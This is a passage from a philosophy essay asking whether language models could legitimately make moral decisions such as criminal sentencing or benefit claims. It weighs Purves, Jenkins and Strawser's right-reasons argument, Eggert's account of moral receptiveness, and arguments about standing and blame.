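Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had narrow machines in mind when they published the right-reasons argument in 2015. The weapons they imagined could make sophisticated decisions about targets but were bad at chess and could not diagnose an illness or pass for human in conversation. They argued that moral judgment does not reduce to a list of rules, so a computer, which they took to work by following rules, could not exercise it.

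This argument is weaker against language models. Developers train them on enormous numbers of examples, so they don't have to write morality down as a complete set of rules. Uber could use such a model to ask the driver when he lent his phone to his brother, compare his answer with the trip records, and then either restore his account or tell him what evidence would change the decision. That would be more of a hearing than three of the four drivers in Amsterdam seem to have had.

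Models may also be more consistent than human judges. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) found that people disagreed with one another much more than different language models did when interpreting legal language. This consistency would make two burglars who deserve the same sentence more likely to get it, although models that agree can still all be wrong.

Combining such a machine with a human reviewer may not provide the benefits of both. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust an algorithm's recommendations more, even when those recommendations were wrong. A fluent argument for refusing a claim could make a tired caseworker less likely to look for what the model missed.

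### Moral receptiveness

In 2023, the philosopher Linda Eggert gave a fuller account of what machines lack, which she calls moral receptiveness. People who have it can perceive the moral features of a situation as moral and reason about how they conflict, including in situations unlike any they have met before. They also want to get the decision right and worry that they might not. Eggert thinks that some decisions ought to be difficult, and that a person who found them easy would be missing something.

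Engineers might try to build a system that acts as if it had duties. Eggert tests this with a variation on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. In Eggert's version, the person looks up moral decisions. She finds this unsatisfying even if the answers are good. She thinks complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires, aware of the alternatives one is giving up. A system that looks up its answers does not do this, so it does not act for the right reasons.

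Eggert does not conclude that people must make every decision. The interest in having a human with moral receptiveness decide might be decisive when a court sentences someone, but it gives no reason to prefer a human for sorting recycling. She leaves open where the line falls between these cases, though she suggests that receptiveness matters most for judgments about what is right or just, and where somebody has to bear a moral sacrifice. This supports human sentencing and may support human decisions about discretionary benefits. It gives less support to having a human check whether a claimant's income is below a fixed limit.

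Eggert's test is whether a decision-maker has moral receptiveness, not whether it is human. She accepts that some people lack it, and remarks that we would not appoint psychopaths as criminal judges. She was writing about narrow systems, but by the same reasoning, a machine that had moral receptiveness would pass. So it matters whether language models have it, or at least act for reasons.

There is a fairly good case that machines that give reasons also act for reasons in some sense. Purves and his co-authors mention two accounts of treating something as a reason. On the first, you have a belief-like attitude that it counts in favour of an act. On the second, it strikes you as important when you think about the act. They deny that a machine could treat something as a reason in either sense. But suppose a model reliably recommends a shorter sentence when it is told that the burglar was stealing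 food, and makes no change when it is told the colour of his coat, even in cases unlike those it was trained on. Someone who defines attitudes by what they do could say that the model treats hunger as a reason and the coat as irrelevant.

Critics can reply that the model may only be imitating how people wrote about their own reasons. The explanation it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer, though the same is true of human judges. More importantly, nothing seems to be at stake for it. Susienka grants that many AI systems are agents in that they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can bear the moral weight of a decision.

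Judging only by their answers, language models now seem to have much of the first two parts of moral receptiveness. The third part, wanting to decide rightly, is much harder to establish. A model trained on what conscientious people write would probably express scruples whether or not it had any, so talking with it about them can't settle the question.

### Missing abilities and missing standing

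Some versions of the objection will therefore weaken as machines improve, and others may not. The right-reasons argument depends largely on what machines can do, though better performance will not persuade critics who think that acting for moral reasons requires consciousness. The object argument weakens if a machine can take in whatever a person wants to say, and the mercy argument weakens if a machine can depart from a guideline for a reason nobody foresaw. The message argument depends on what people think of machines, which could change in either direction.

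The interpersonal argument and the argument from blame both depend on who makes the decision. Suppose a retired judge stands up in the public gallery and announces exactly the sentence the burglar deserves. She has the necessary abilities but no standing to sentence him, because nobody has appointed her to this case. A machine might likewise lack standing, however well it reasons.

But a parliament could pass a law appointing a machine, just as it provides for the appointment of judges. The objector therefore has to identify a kind of standing that no law can confer. The most promising candidate is the standing of a fellow person subject to the same demands. The judge who jails the burglar lives under the law she applies, and another court could jail her if she broke into a house. The burglar can blame her if she is unfair, and she can be ashamed of it. A program has no liberty to lose, and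 probably no one can really blame it.

A defender of machine judges could say that the state can answer for the program. States do act through institutions, and few people think this wrongs anyone. However, institutions answer for what they do through people. A minister could defend the policy of sentencing by machine, but to justify the burglar's sentence she would first have to study his case. If she did that and could change the sentence, she would be acting as a human reviewer.

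How much it matters that a person decides depends on the decision. It matters a lot in sentencing, if a sentence is supposed to express blame. It matters much less to the woman whose benefit claim fails, because a machine that listened to her and explained the rule would address most of what she could reasonably complain about. It matters even less to the job applicant, since rejecting her requires no authority over her. The soldier's case is less clear, because the argument from blame does not cover him but Nagel's requirement still seems to call for a person to make the decision.

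Even this gap might close if machines became persons. But a machine that was a person would have dignity of its own, so it would be wrong for a court to treat it merely as a means of getting through cases.
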